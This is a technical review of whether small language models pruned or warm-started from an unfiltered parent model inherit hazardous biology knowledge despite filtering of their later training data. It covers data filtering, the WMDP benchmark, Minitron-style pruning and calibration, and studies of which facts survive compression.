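# Hazardous knowledge in small models pruned or initialized from unfiltered parent models

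## Filtered training data and models cut from larger models

A developer can make a small language model by training one from scratch, or by cutting parts out of a large trained model (the parent) and training what remains (the student) for a while longer. The second method costs far less because the student keeps much of what the parent learned. That may include hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and procedures that could help someone cause mass harm. For example, if the parent's training text included material useful for making biological weapons, the student may retain some of that knowledge even if the developer carefully removes such text from all later training. Researchers mostly study hazardous knowledge using harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones.

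### Pretraining and the case for filtering

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model so that the tokens that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the loss

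L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and p_θ is the probability the model gave. Nobody enters facts about viruses by hand. But a model that stores such facts predicts virology papers better, so pretraining on virology papers tends to leave the facts in the model. Post-training follows, and turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic describes this same order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026.

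The θ in the formula stands for the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes from its input. The weights hold whatever the model retains from training. A single fact is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so a developer cannot simply find the virology knowledge and delete it. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then copy such an open-weight model and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies.

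Developers apply most safeguards after pretraining. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, or attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. These methods tend to suppress knowledge more than they remove it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of further training can restore what current unlearning methods suppress. Citing several such results, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability already present in a pretrained model is extremely hard to remove.

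Developers can filter training data to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, searching the text for hazardous documents and removing them before training begins. This is feasible because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, some kinds of data contribute far more than others to dangerous capabilities, virology papers being the usual example. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Not all developers do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to a later date. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights at all, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

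### Why filtering works from a fresh start

The argument for filtering is that a model cannot recall information that was absent from its training. This assumes that the starting weights hold no hazardous knowledge, that training supplies none, and that the model cannot infer it from the remaining data. The first assumption holds for a fresh start, in which training begins from random weights, because random weights contain no knowledge of virology.

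People have mostly argued about the second and third. Filters miss things, and small leaks can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from scraps of French quoted inside them. Against the third premise, a commenter on O'Brien's online summary of his filtering research objected that a capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry, helped by fragments in news and fiction. I.e., the same reasoning that makes the model useful would undo the filter. The objection seems to me-

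rit less weight for a small model, which has less general science to rebuild from. The first premise has drawn little argument, because with random weights it holds by construction.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of this reasoning on language models. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from random weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase richer in scientific papers and instructions. They trained one model on unfiltered data and filtered the data for the others using a list of 6,178 terms that occur mainly in papers on sensitive biology. Their strong filter dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase (about 34 million) and 9.36% in the second. A weaker filter passed some flagged documents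 to a classifier for further review. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over their data, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The strong filter is deliberately crude. Its term list caught about 98% of the sensitive documents in a labelled test set, but when the test included ordinary web pages, more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

### What WMDP measures

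The researchers tested what the models had learned with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Openly publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the benchmark covers precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. For example, it includes reverse genetics, a set of methods for reconstructing viruses, but not a recipe for smallpox. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks what an attacker needs, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the components.

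Scores on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 biology questions, can also mislead because a model can beat chance without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the question. The researchers therefore made two corrected subsets. The robust subset has 868 questions and leaves out the 405 that all three models got right without seeing the question. The cloze subset has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. The test computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

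The correction may discard questions that test real knowledge along with those that can be answered by shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, found flaws in all of them, but also warns that relying only on whether a model can answer without seeing the question overstates the flaws. A model might pick the one true statement out of four because it knows the biology. The unfiltered model got 73% of the 405 discarded questions right and the strongly filtered one 49%, a gap that is hard to explain if those questions tested only guesswork.

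### What the filter removed

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | varies |

Filtering reduced the model's score to chance on the cloze questions. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered model still scored 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would account for some of the remaining 10 points. Leaked or inferred knowledge could also account for some of them. The team checked that the filtered models weren't merely unused to the format. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered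 model and a weakly filtered one by about two points, leaving the gap between them in place.

A score at chance doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, but the filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject during long further training. They were not strong models, however. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the public biology questions.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They also trained models from scratch, and their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That cut the above-chance part of the score by a third, compared with about 42% for the strong filter on the robust questions. The comparison is rough because the models and question sets differ. Some evidence suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger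 models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, removing whole documents reduced medical ability as much as a roughly 30-fold cut in training compute would have, and removing individual tokens reduced it as much as a 7,000-fold cut.

All of these models had a fresh start.

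### Pruning, distillation and warm starts

Many small models are made by pruning, which removes parts of a larger trained model. A developer can take out whole layers (depth pruning), narrow the layers by removing channels (width pruning), or set individual weights to zero (sparse pruning). The pruning ratio is the share of the parent's parameters removed, so cutting 8 billion parameters to 4 billion is a ratio of 50%. Pruning makes the model perform worse, and the developer restores its performance by retraining it on far less text than the parent was trained on. NVIDIA's Minitron models are a well-known example.

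Distillation trains a student to match the outputs of another model, the teacher. At each position the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns from the whole set of probabilities, where ordinary training would use only the token that came next. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_teacher(x) log [p_teacher(x) / p_student(x)],

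summed over possible tokens x. It is zero when the two agree exactly. People also use the word more loosely, for training on text that a teacher has written, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) does. The teacher is often the parent, but it needn't be, and a distilled student can begin from random weights.

A warm start is training that begins from the weights of an existing model, the parent, instead of random ones. A developer can prune the parent, combine its weights into a smaller set, or keep its size and continue training. Developers use warm starts because the new model doesn't have to learn grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge from scratch.

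Pruning a model from an unfiltered parent breaks the first premise of the argument for filtering. Suppose someone pruned the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model by half and retrained it only on text that had passed the strong filter. Every document in the retraining would be clean, but the starting weights would already reflect the about 34 million documents that the filter was supposed to keep out. Pruning might destroy what the parent had learned from them, or retraining might overwrite it. The strongly filtered model's score of 24.44% doesn't show whether either would happen, because that model never had the knowledge. It is also the wrong size for a proper comparison, which requires a filtered control, a model of the pruned model's size trained from scratch on only filtered data.

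### Three routes into a student

Hazardous knowledge can reach a student model through its starting weights, its teacher's outputs, or the text used in retraining. Filtering that text blocks only the third route. The main subject here is inheritance through the starting weights, which is easy to confuse with a teacher's influence because one unfiltered parent often supplies both the weights and the outputs.

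*Beyond Owls* (2026), a study of what passes between models in distillation, points out that a teacher can give probability to tokens that appear nowhere in the filtered text, so its outputs may carry information the text lacks. A developer could prevent this by using a teacher trained on filtered data, or no teacher, but the student would still start from the same weights.

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights, using Korean as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then used the English-only model as the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students trained until their outputs nearly matched the teacher's on English and Korean text. When the researchers then trained both on Korean for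 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher.

Since both models had the same teacher, the difference must come from the starting weights. It is less clear how far this applies to pruned models. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, a far larger share than hazardous documents would have in practice, and the researchers removed no layers or channels before retraining.

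## How pruning copies a parent's weights into a student

In many pruning methods, the remaining weights are exact copies of the parent's. To decide what to delete, a developer usually runs a small sample of text through the parent and looks for parts that respond weakly. The choice of sample could therefore affect how much hazardous knowledge the student inherits, although the evidence for this is indirect.

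### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Between layers, the network represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the hidden size, and each position is a hidden channel. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has several heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, expanding its list into a longer one and then compressing it again. The length of the longer list is the feed-forward size, and its positions are feed-forward channels, or neurons. A channel's activation is the number it holds for a particular token.

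### The Minitron procedure

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) introduced the Minitron procedure in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* and used it to cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 from 15.6 billion parameters to about 8 billion and then to about 4 billion.

They begin by drawing 1,024 samples at random from the parent's pretraining data. This is the calibration set. They run it through the parent, without any training, and record the activations. Each head, neuron and hidden channel i then gets an importance score:

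F_head(i) = Σ ‖Attn(X W_Q,i, X W_K,i, X W_V,i)‖₂

F_neuron(i) = Σ X · W_1,i

F_hidden(i) = Σ LN(X)_i

Here X is the input to that part of the network. W_Q,i, W_K,i and W_V,i are the weights of head i, W_1,i contains the weights leading into neuron i, and LN is layer normalization, which rescales the hidden channels. Each sum runs over all samples and tokens, so the score reflects how strongly the part responds to the calibration text.

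A plain sum turned out not to be the best choice. The researchers got better results by averaging the absolute activations over the tokens of each sample, and then combining the samples with a root of summed squares:

s_i = √( Σ_b [ (1/T) Σ_t |a_i(b,t)| ]² ),

where a_i(b,t) is the activation of part i on token t of sample b, and T is the number of tokens in a sample. Hidden channels run through the whole network, so their scores also add up across layers.

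Layers need a different score. One option is to delete a layer and measure how much worse the parent then predicts text. Another is block importance, which compares the list X_i that enters layer i with the list X_(i+1) that leaves it:

BI(i) = 1 − E[ (X_i · X_(i+1)) / (‖X_i‖ ‖X_(i+1)‖) ],

where E is the average over calibration tokens. The fraction equals one when both lists point in the same direction, so a layer that changes little scores close to zero.

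The developer then ranks the parts, deletes the lowest-scoring ones and trims the weight matrices to fit. Removing hidden channels and neurons deletes rows and columns, and the remaining entries keep their values. But when Minitron reduces a layer to K heads, it replaces some of the surviving heads with head_i + (head_i − head_(2K−i+1)), where head_(2K−i+1) is a deleted head. Muralidharan and colleagues did this to preserve knowledge from the deleted heads, and it improved accuracy.

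The last step is retraining, with the parent as the teacher. Minitron 8B was retrained on 94 billion tokens. Nemotron-3 8B, which NVIDIA trained from scratch, needed 3.8 trillion, or 40 times as many. Pruning cuts the compute for the whole family of three models only 1.8-fold, because NVIDIA still has to train the largest one in full.

### Cutting Llama-3.1-8B in half

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) applied the procedure to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The NVIDIA researchers had no access to the 15 trillion tokens Meta had trained the model on, so they used their own dataset for pruning and retraining. They also trained the parent on about 100 billion more tokens from that dataset to make it a better teacher. So a developer can prune a model without knowing what was in its parent's training data.

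The width-pruned student keeps all 32 layers and all the attention heads. Its hidden size falls from 4,096 to 3,072 (75% of the original), and its feed-forward size falls from 14,336 to 9,216 (64.3%). Each feed-forward matrix has one dimension for hidden channels and one for neurons, and pruning keeps an entry only if it keeps both its channel and its neuron. The student therefore copies 0.75 × 0.643, or about 48%, of each matrix's entries unchanged from the parent, which is 28.3 million of 58.7 million.

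The other matrices lose less, because only their hidden side shrinks. The published dimensions give these totals:

| Part of the model | Parent | Student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrices | 5.64 billion | 2.72 billion | 48% |
| Attention matrices | 1.34 billion | 1.01 billion | 75% |
| Token tables (input and output) | 1.05 billion | 0.79 billion | 75% |
| Total | 8.03 billion | 4.51 billion | 56% |

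People usually describe this as a 50% cut, though it removes only 44% of the parameters.

The copied weights don't reproduce the parent's computation exactly, because a neuron that used to add up 4,096 weighted inputs now adds up 3,072. The missing inputs were small on the calibration text, so the neuron should respond to similar text much as it did before. Its response could change more on very different text, where the missing inputs may have been large.

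After the cut, the student trained on 94 billion tokens, under 1% of what Meta had used for the parent.

### Coarser and finer cuts

Sreenivas and colleagues also made a depth-pruned student of almost the same size by removing 16 of the 32 layers and keeping every weight in the rest. When they chose which layers to remove by scoring each one individually, the student did no better than chance on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. When they instead removed a continuous block, layers 16 to 31, it scored 59.5%. The depth-pruned student runs 2.7 times as fast as the parent, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned student, but is less accurate overall.

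A developer can also remove layers and shrink the ones that remain. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) cut a Polish model from 50 layers to 40 and its feed-forward size from 14,336 to 11,264, but kept the hidden size unchanged. In the remaining layers, the student starts with all of the parent's attention weights and 79% of its feed-forward weights.

Sparse pruning makes the finest cuts and leaves the matrices the same shape. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared two common methods with coarser ones. Wanda scores the weight from input j to output i as

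s_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂,

its size multiplied by the strength of its input on the calibration text. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, so that each layer's output on the calibration text stays as close as possible to the original. Its survivors are therefore not exact copies.

Xu, Lu and colleagues note that, at the same pruning ratio, finer cuts generally preserve more of the parent's performance. From comparisons with networks trained from scratch, they infer that the student inherits knowledge through the parent's weight values rather than its network shape, most clearly in sparse pruning. But finer cuts bring less speed. On their hardware, halving the number of layers made training 1.9 times as fast and width pruning made it 1.4 times as fast, while sparse pruning gave no gain. Some NVIDIA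 chips can speed up sparse networks if two of every four weights are zero in a regular pattern.

Sheared LLaMA replaces the scores with learned masks. A mask is an adjustable number z attached to a layer, head or channel, and it scales that part's contribution up or down. Training adjusts the masks and the weights θ together to minimize

L(θ ⊙ z) + Σ_c [ λ_c (ŝ_c − s_c*) + φ_c (ŝ_c − s_c*)² ],

where L is the usual prediction loss, ŝ_c is the model's current size along dimension c (such as the number of layers), s_c* is the target size, and λ_c and φ_c set the penalty for missing it. The method then deletes the parts whose masks have fallen close to zero. According to Kinas and colleagues, Sheared LLaMA produced models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters from LLaMA-2-7B for 3% of the original pretraining compute. Here the weights have already moved a little by the time of the cut, but they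 still descend from the parent's.

### Cascade Distillation

Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by repeatedly pruning and retraining one parent, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. *Ministral 3* (2026) calls the method Cascade Distillation. Mistral pruned the parent to 14 billion parameters and retrained the result to match the parent's outputs. It then pruned that retrained model to 8 billion, retrained it, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The original parent was the teacher at every stage. At each size, Mistral trained a copy of the model on longer documents to produce the finished base model, and pruned the version without that training to make the next size.

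Each Ministral model trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, far more than a Minitron student but far fewer than Llama 3 (15 trillion) or Qwen 3 (36 trillion). Mistral points out that one can view the whole process as continued pretraining of the parent, with pruning along the way.

Pruning in steps can produce a better student. Muralidharan and colleagues found that cutting their 15-billion-parameter model directly to 4 billion parameters, a 73% reduction, gave a worse student than first pruning it to 8 billion and retraining it.

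Mistral reduces the number of hidden channels using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most across a calibration batch. It rotates the weights to line up with these directions, then drops the directions with the least variation. Each remaining value is a weighted sum of several of the parent's weights, so a direct comparison would not find matching values, even though the student's weights come entirely from the parent's.

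In a cascade, each cut might delete some hazardous knowledge, and each round of retraining on filtered text might overwrite more. The 3-billion-parameter model's feed-forward matrices have 22% as many entries as the 14-billion-parameter model's, and there are two rounds of retraining between the two models. But no stage trains the language model from scratch. If the 24-billion-parameter parent had hazardous knowledge, whatever survived one stage would be in the starting weights of the next, and any that remained in the three smaller models would come from the same parent.

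### Warm starts without importance scores

A developer can copy weights without scoring them. *Initializing models with larger ones* (2024), cited by Xu, Lu and colleagues, found that small models train better when they start from weights that a fixed rule selects from a large model. Such a rule might be to take every second layer or the first 3,072 hidden channels. Sreenivas and colleagues used random pruning as one of their baselines. Each Ministral 3 model includes an unchanged copy of the parent's 410-million-parameter image encoder, which Mistral kept frozen during pretraining.

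Importance scores therefore make the student better, but inheritance doesn't depend on them. Keeping a random 64% of the neurons would keep, on average, 64% of those that respond to any given subject, including virology. Choosing neurons by importance score could keep a larger or smaller share of those that respond to hazardous subjects, depending on the calibration text.

### What the calibration text changes

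A developer who filters the retraining data may well calibrate on filtered text too, since Sreenivas and colleagues used one dataset for both. Parts of the parent that respond mainly to hazardous text would then look unimportant, and pruning might delete them.

The Minitron formula indicates how large this effect could be in an extreme case. Suppose one neuron responds only to virology, with an average activation of a on a share p of the N samples and zero on the rest, while a general neuron responds to every sample with an average activation of g. The virology neuron scores a√(pN) and the general neuron scores g√N, so the virology neuron ranks higher only if a is greater than g/√p. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter flagged 8.42% of web documents, which would be about 86 in a random 1,024. At that rate, the virology neuron's activations would have to be 3.4 times as large as the general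 neuron's. If only 1% of the samples concerned virology, they would have to be ten times as large. If none did, the virology neuron would score zero, however strongly it responded to virology papers. On this reasoning, even an unfiltered sample does little to keep neurons for rare subjects from being pruned, and a sample with those subjects filtered out does nothing.

Real neurons are unlikely to be this specialised, because facts are usually spread over many shared weights. A filtered sample would still include ordinary biology, and many of the neurons involved in virology would presumably respond to it. So the calculation gives an upper limit on what filtering the calibration set could do.

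There is good evidence that calibration text can decide which abilities survive. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward part into many experts and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers removed half the experts from Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and images, using a calibration set made up mainly of conversations about natural images. The model's score on questions about charts fell from 85.3% to 69.6%. When charts made up 300 of the 1,000 calibration samples, it scored 83.5%. The researchers suggest that the chart experts were mostly idle during calibration, so the pruning method scored them too low. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) likewise found that changing the subject of the calibration text changes which experts a method removes. The same mechanism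 might remove hazardous knowledge, but an expert is a separate module that can sit idle, which makes it easier to single out than knowledge spread across shared channels. The model also kept about four-fifths of its chart score even when the calibration set was mainly about natural images.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, tested models that aren't divided into experts. They set 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, using 128 sequences of calibration text from different sources, and did no retraining. The table gives the share of the parent's score that each pruned model kept. C4 is web text, MetaMath is mathematics problems, and the balanced set is equal parts general text, common sense, code and mathematics.

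| Method | Calibration text | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| SparseGPT | Balanced | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| Wanda | MetaMath | 35.3% | 6.7% | 17.9% |
| Wanda | Balanced | 40.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |

With SparseGPT, the model lost the ability to write code when calibrated on web text but kept half of it when calibrated on the balanced set, and the switch barely reduced general ability. If pruning affected hazardous knowledge the same way, using a calibration set without such knowledge could destroy much of it.

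Wanda is the better guide to Minitron, however, because both leave the remaining weights unchanged, while SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust them. On Llama, the balanced set helped much less with Wanda than with SparseGPT. But on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised Wanda's code retention from 8.7% to 46.1%, so the choice of which weights to keep can matter a great deal by itself. The balanced set also helped more when more weights were removed. With SparseGPT on Llama, its overall advantage over C4 was 18.8 points with 60% of the weights removed and 4.6 points with 30% removed.

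These were single weights, but most small models come from removing whole channels or layers. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) removed feed-forward channels amounting to about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters. It replaced a calibration set of prompts with the parent's own responses and gave extra weight to the tokens that pruning damaged most. Most of the selected channels stayed the same, but accuracy on a hard mathematics competition immediately after pruning rose from 2.2% to 25.7%. After retraining, accuracy was 41.7% with the original calibration and 48.5% with the new one. The text and the weighting changed together, so it is unclear how much the text contributed.

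The retraining used responses from the unpruned parent, which could have helped repair the damage to the model's mathematical ability. A similar loss of hazardous knowledge might last longer if the model were retrained on filtered text, because that text would contain no hazardous documents to repair it. This is an inference, and it doesn't account for what the parent's outputs could restore when the parent is also the teacher.

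Other results suggest that calibration matters less. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that scores stopped improving after about 15 calibration samples, and concluded that importance depends mostly on the model, not the particular examples. But that experiment varied the number of samples, not their subject. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) compared calibration on C4 with calibration on Wikipedia text, and found that average accuracy differed by only about two points. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 52.1% with C4 and 43.7% with Wikipedia. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) also found that the effect varied by task. Results on a set of school science questions depended strongly on the calibration text, while results on several other tasks hardly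 did.

*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) recommends calibrating on varied text, because a narrow sample biases the scores toward its own subject. A developer who followed this advice and then filtered out hazardous biology would still have a broad sample that includes plenty of ordinary science. That sample would be much closer to the parent's original data than web text is to code. Filtering the calibration set would therefore probably remove some hazardous knowledge, but far from all of it.

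None of these experiments measured hazardous knowledge, so the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would take fairly little compute. A developer could prune the same unfiltered parent twice, once with ordinary calibration text and once with filtered text, and compare the two students on WMDP before retraining either. Mild pruning would be best, since severe pruning could reduce both students' scores to chance and hide any difference.

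## How much knowledge survives pruning and retraining

Researchers have mostly tested pruned models on ordinary knowledge, such as trivia, capital cities and school science. Pruning alone destroys much of this knowledge, and facts with rare answers tend to be lost first. Retraining then brings scores on general tests back close to the parent's. Some of that recovery comes from the retraining text, and some is inherited from the parent's weights.

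### Facts lost in the cut

Pruning damages some abilities more than others. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed individual weights from OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining. They measured the share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. For trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, the limit was about 30% on one dataset and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the limit rose to between 50% and 60%. It was 70% when the passage contradicted a real fact and the model had to answer according to the passage. Models that had lost 60% of their weights could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt.

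These models are now old, and released pruned models such as Minitron are made with coarser cuts followed by retraining. But Jin and colleagues found the same split between larger and smaller models that were trained separately, which suggests that recall of facts depends on size itself. If so, a student with half its parent's parameters would hold fewer facts, however skilfully the developer pruned it.

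More recent work seems to show the opposite. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests after Wanda set half its weights to zero. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Jin and colleagues made the model write the answer, so a model that had forgotten it scored zero. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple choice, so a model that has forgotten everything still scores 25% by guessing among four options. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, Wanda pruning lowered the score from 61.4% to 40.6%. The pruned model kept 66% of the original score, but only 43% of the original margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

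The way pruning methods are developed may also favour quiz knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues point out that developers usually judge these methods by tests like MMLU, so the field has in effect optimized for those tests. *WUSPruner* (October 2026), a structured pruning method, substantially outperforms two earlier ones on knowledge-heavy tests. A method that keeps more of a parent model's knowledge of ordinary biology would presumably keep more of its knowledge of hazardous biology too.

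### A shared order of failure

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (November 2026), Wang and Bagci tried to determine which capabilities models lose first. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision. They tested the models on 16 tasks in four answer formats at increasing levels of damage, and recorded most of their predictions beforehand.

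For each combination m of task and format, they measured the share of above-guessing accuracy that remained after a dose d, and fitted a simple curve to it:

c_m(d) = [a_m(d) − κ_m] / [a_m(0) − κ_m] ≈ exp(−n_m h(d)).

Here a_m(d) is the accuracy after the damage, a_m(0) is the accuracy before it, and κ_m is the accuracy from guessing. The strength of the damage, h(d), is the same for every task. The fragility n_m depends on the task and format, and tasks with a higher value fail earlier.

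Tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the kind of damage. Within a model, the tasks' fragilities had a median correlation of 0.90 between two kinds of random damage, and 0.875 between random damage and the three compression methods. This matters for structured pruning because silencing neurons and removing layers resemble width and depth pruning, except that a developer would choose the parts by importance. Wang and Bagci didn't test structured pruning with importance scores, but when they removed individual weights, importance scores made little difference to the order.

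Tasks failed early if the intact model had scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. Recalling the capitals of well-known countries was among the last abilities to fail, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task.

Facts with rare answers also failed early. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and looked only at questions the intact model had answered correctly. The count correlated with survival at 0.42 for capital cities (where they counted how often the country and capital appeared together) and at 0.38 for school science. The correlation was only 0.08 in a control task, where the models looked up codes given in the prompt and didn't need to remember the answer.

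Answer format made the largest difference. Under compression, fragility was 1.4 times as high when a model had to write the bare answer as when it chose among options, and 2.1 times as high when it had to put the answer in a simple data format. By the formula, a model that keeps 80% of its above-guessing score on multiple-choice questions would keep about 73% (0.8^1.4) when writing the answer, and one that keeps 50% would keep about 38%. WMDP is mostly multiple-choice, so a pruned student's WMDP score probably overstates how much of the parent's hazardous knowledge it can write out without seeing answer options.

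The shared order did not hold for tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving problems step by step. Only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept their place in it, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. Wang and Bagci therefore limit their claims to short answers. They also did not retrain the pruned models, so their results describe those models at their weakest.

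### Whether hazardous details count as rare knowledge

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The models kept a larger share of their accuracy on facts about obscure people and things than on facts about famous ones. They still knew more about the famous ones in absolute terms, unless the damage was severe enough to erase nearly all their knowledge. If pruning removed rare facts first, it might remove the most specialised hazardous details while leaving general biology in place, but these results are evidence against that premise.

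Wang and Bagci offer two explanations. First, they say that Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how well known the subject was, but survival depends on how common the answer is. An obscure politician's nationality may be a very common word. In the data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival when the country's frequency was held constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when the capital's was held constant. Second, they say that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew. This explanation is incomplete, because Wu and colleagues also counted losses among questions the intact model had answered correctly. After they removed about 5% of Llama's layers, it lost 19% of those answers for obscure subjects and 38% to 40% for better-known ones, though the pattern was less consistent on a second dataset. The first explanation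 looks stronger, and it means that a fact is not especially fragile just because its subject is rare.

Some hazardous knowledge is common in training data and some is rare. Sensitive biology as a subject isn't especially rare, judging by the share of web documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter flagged, though many of those documents were harmless. Many answers to WMDP questions are also terms that appear throughout ordinary biology. But a particular step in a laboratory procedure might appear in only a handful of papers, and the parent model might recall it by only a narrow margin. Pruning is most likely to remove details like these.

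Rare facts tend to be lost earlier, but rarity is a weak safeguard because many rare facts survive pruning that removes common ones. Averaged over all the damage, models kept 17 percentage points less of their ability on the rarest quarter of answers than on the most common quarter. The equivalent difference was 33 points between tasks and 42 points between formats.

An average score can hide which facts a student has lost. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression, which barely changed the usual summary scores, made models fail 22% to 35% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, found similarly concentrated losses in much older models. A student with nearly the same WMDP score as its parent could therefore lack some of the parent's hazardous knowledge, and a developer would have to compare their answers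 question by question to find out.

### Retraining compared with a fresh start

Developers normally retrain a pruned model before releasing it. To find out how much the parent's weights still contribute after retraining, Xu, Lu and colleagues compared pruned students with randomly initialized models of the same shape.

They first trained a parent with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens from DCLM, a large collection of web text. They pruned it by about half in several ways and retrained each resulting student on 50 billion different tokens from the same collection. They then trained two models of each student's shape from random weights, one on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion tokens used for the parent and student. They didn't use a teacher model in any of the training, so the students could inherit from the parent only through its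 weights.

The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, school science and reading. The parent scored 68.6%, and guessing would score about 34%. The FLAP method removes attention heads and neurons, and "2 of 4" means the sparse method had to zero two of every four weights.

| Pruning method | Right after the cut | Retrained on 50 billion | Fresh start, 50 billion | Fresh start, 250 billion |
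|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron width | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 48.6% | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 63.3% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2 of 4 | 56.0% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, any weights | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
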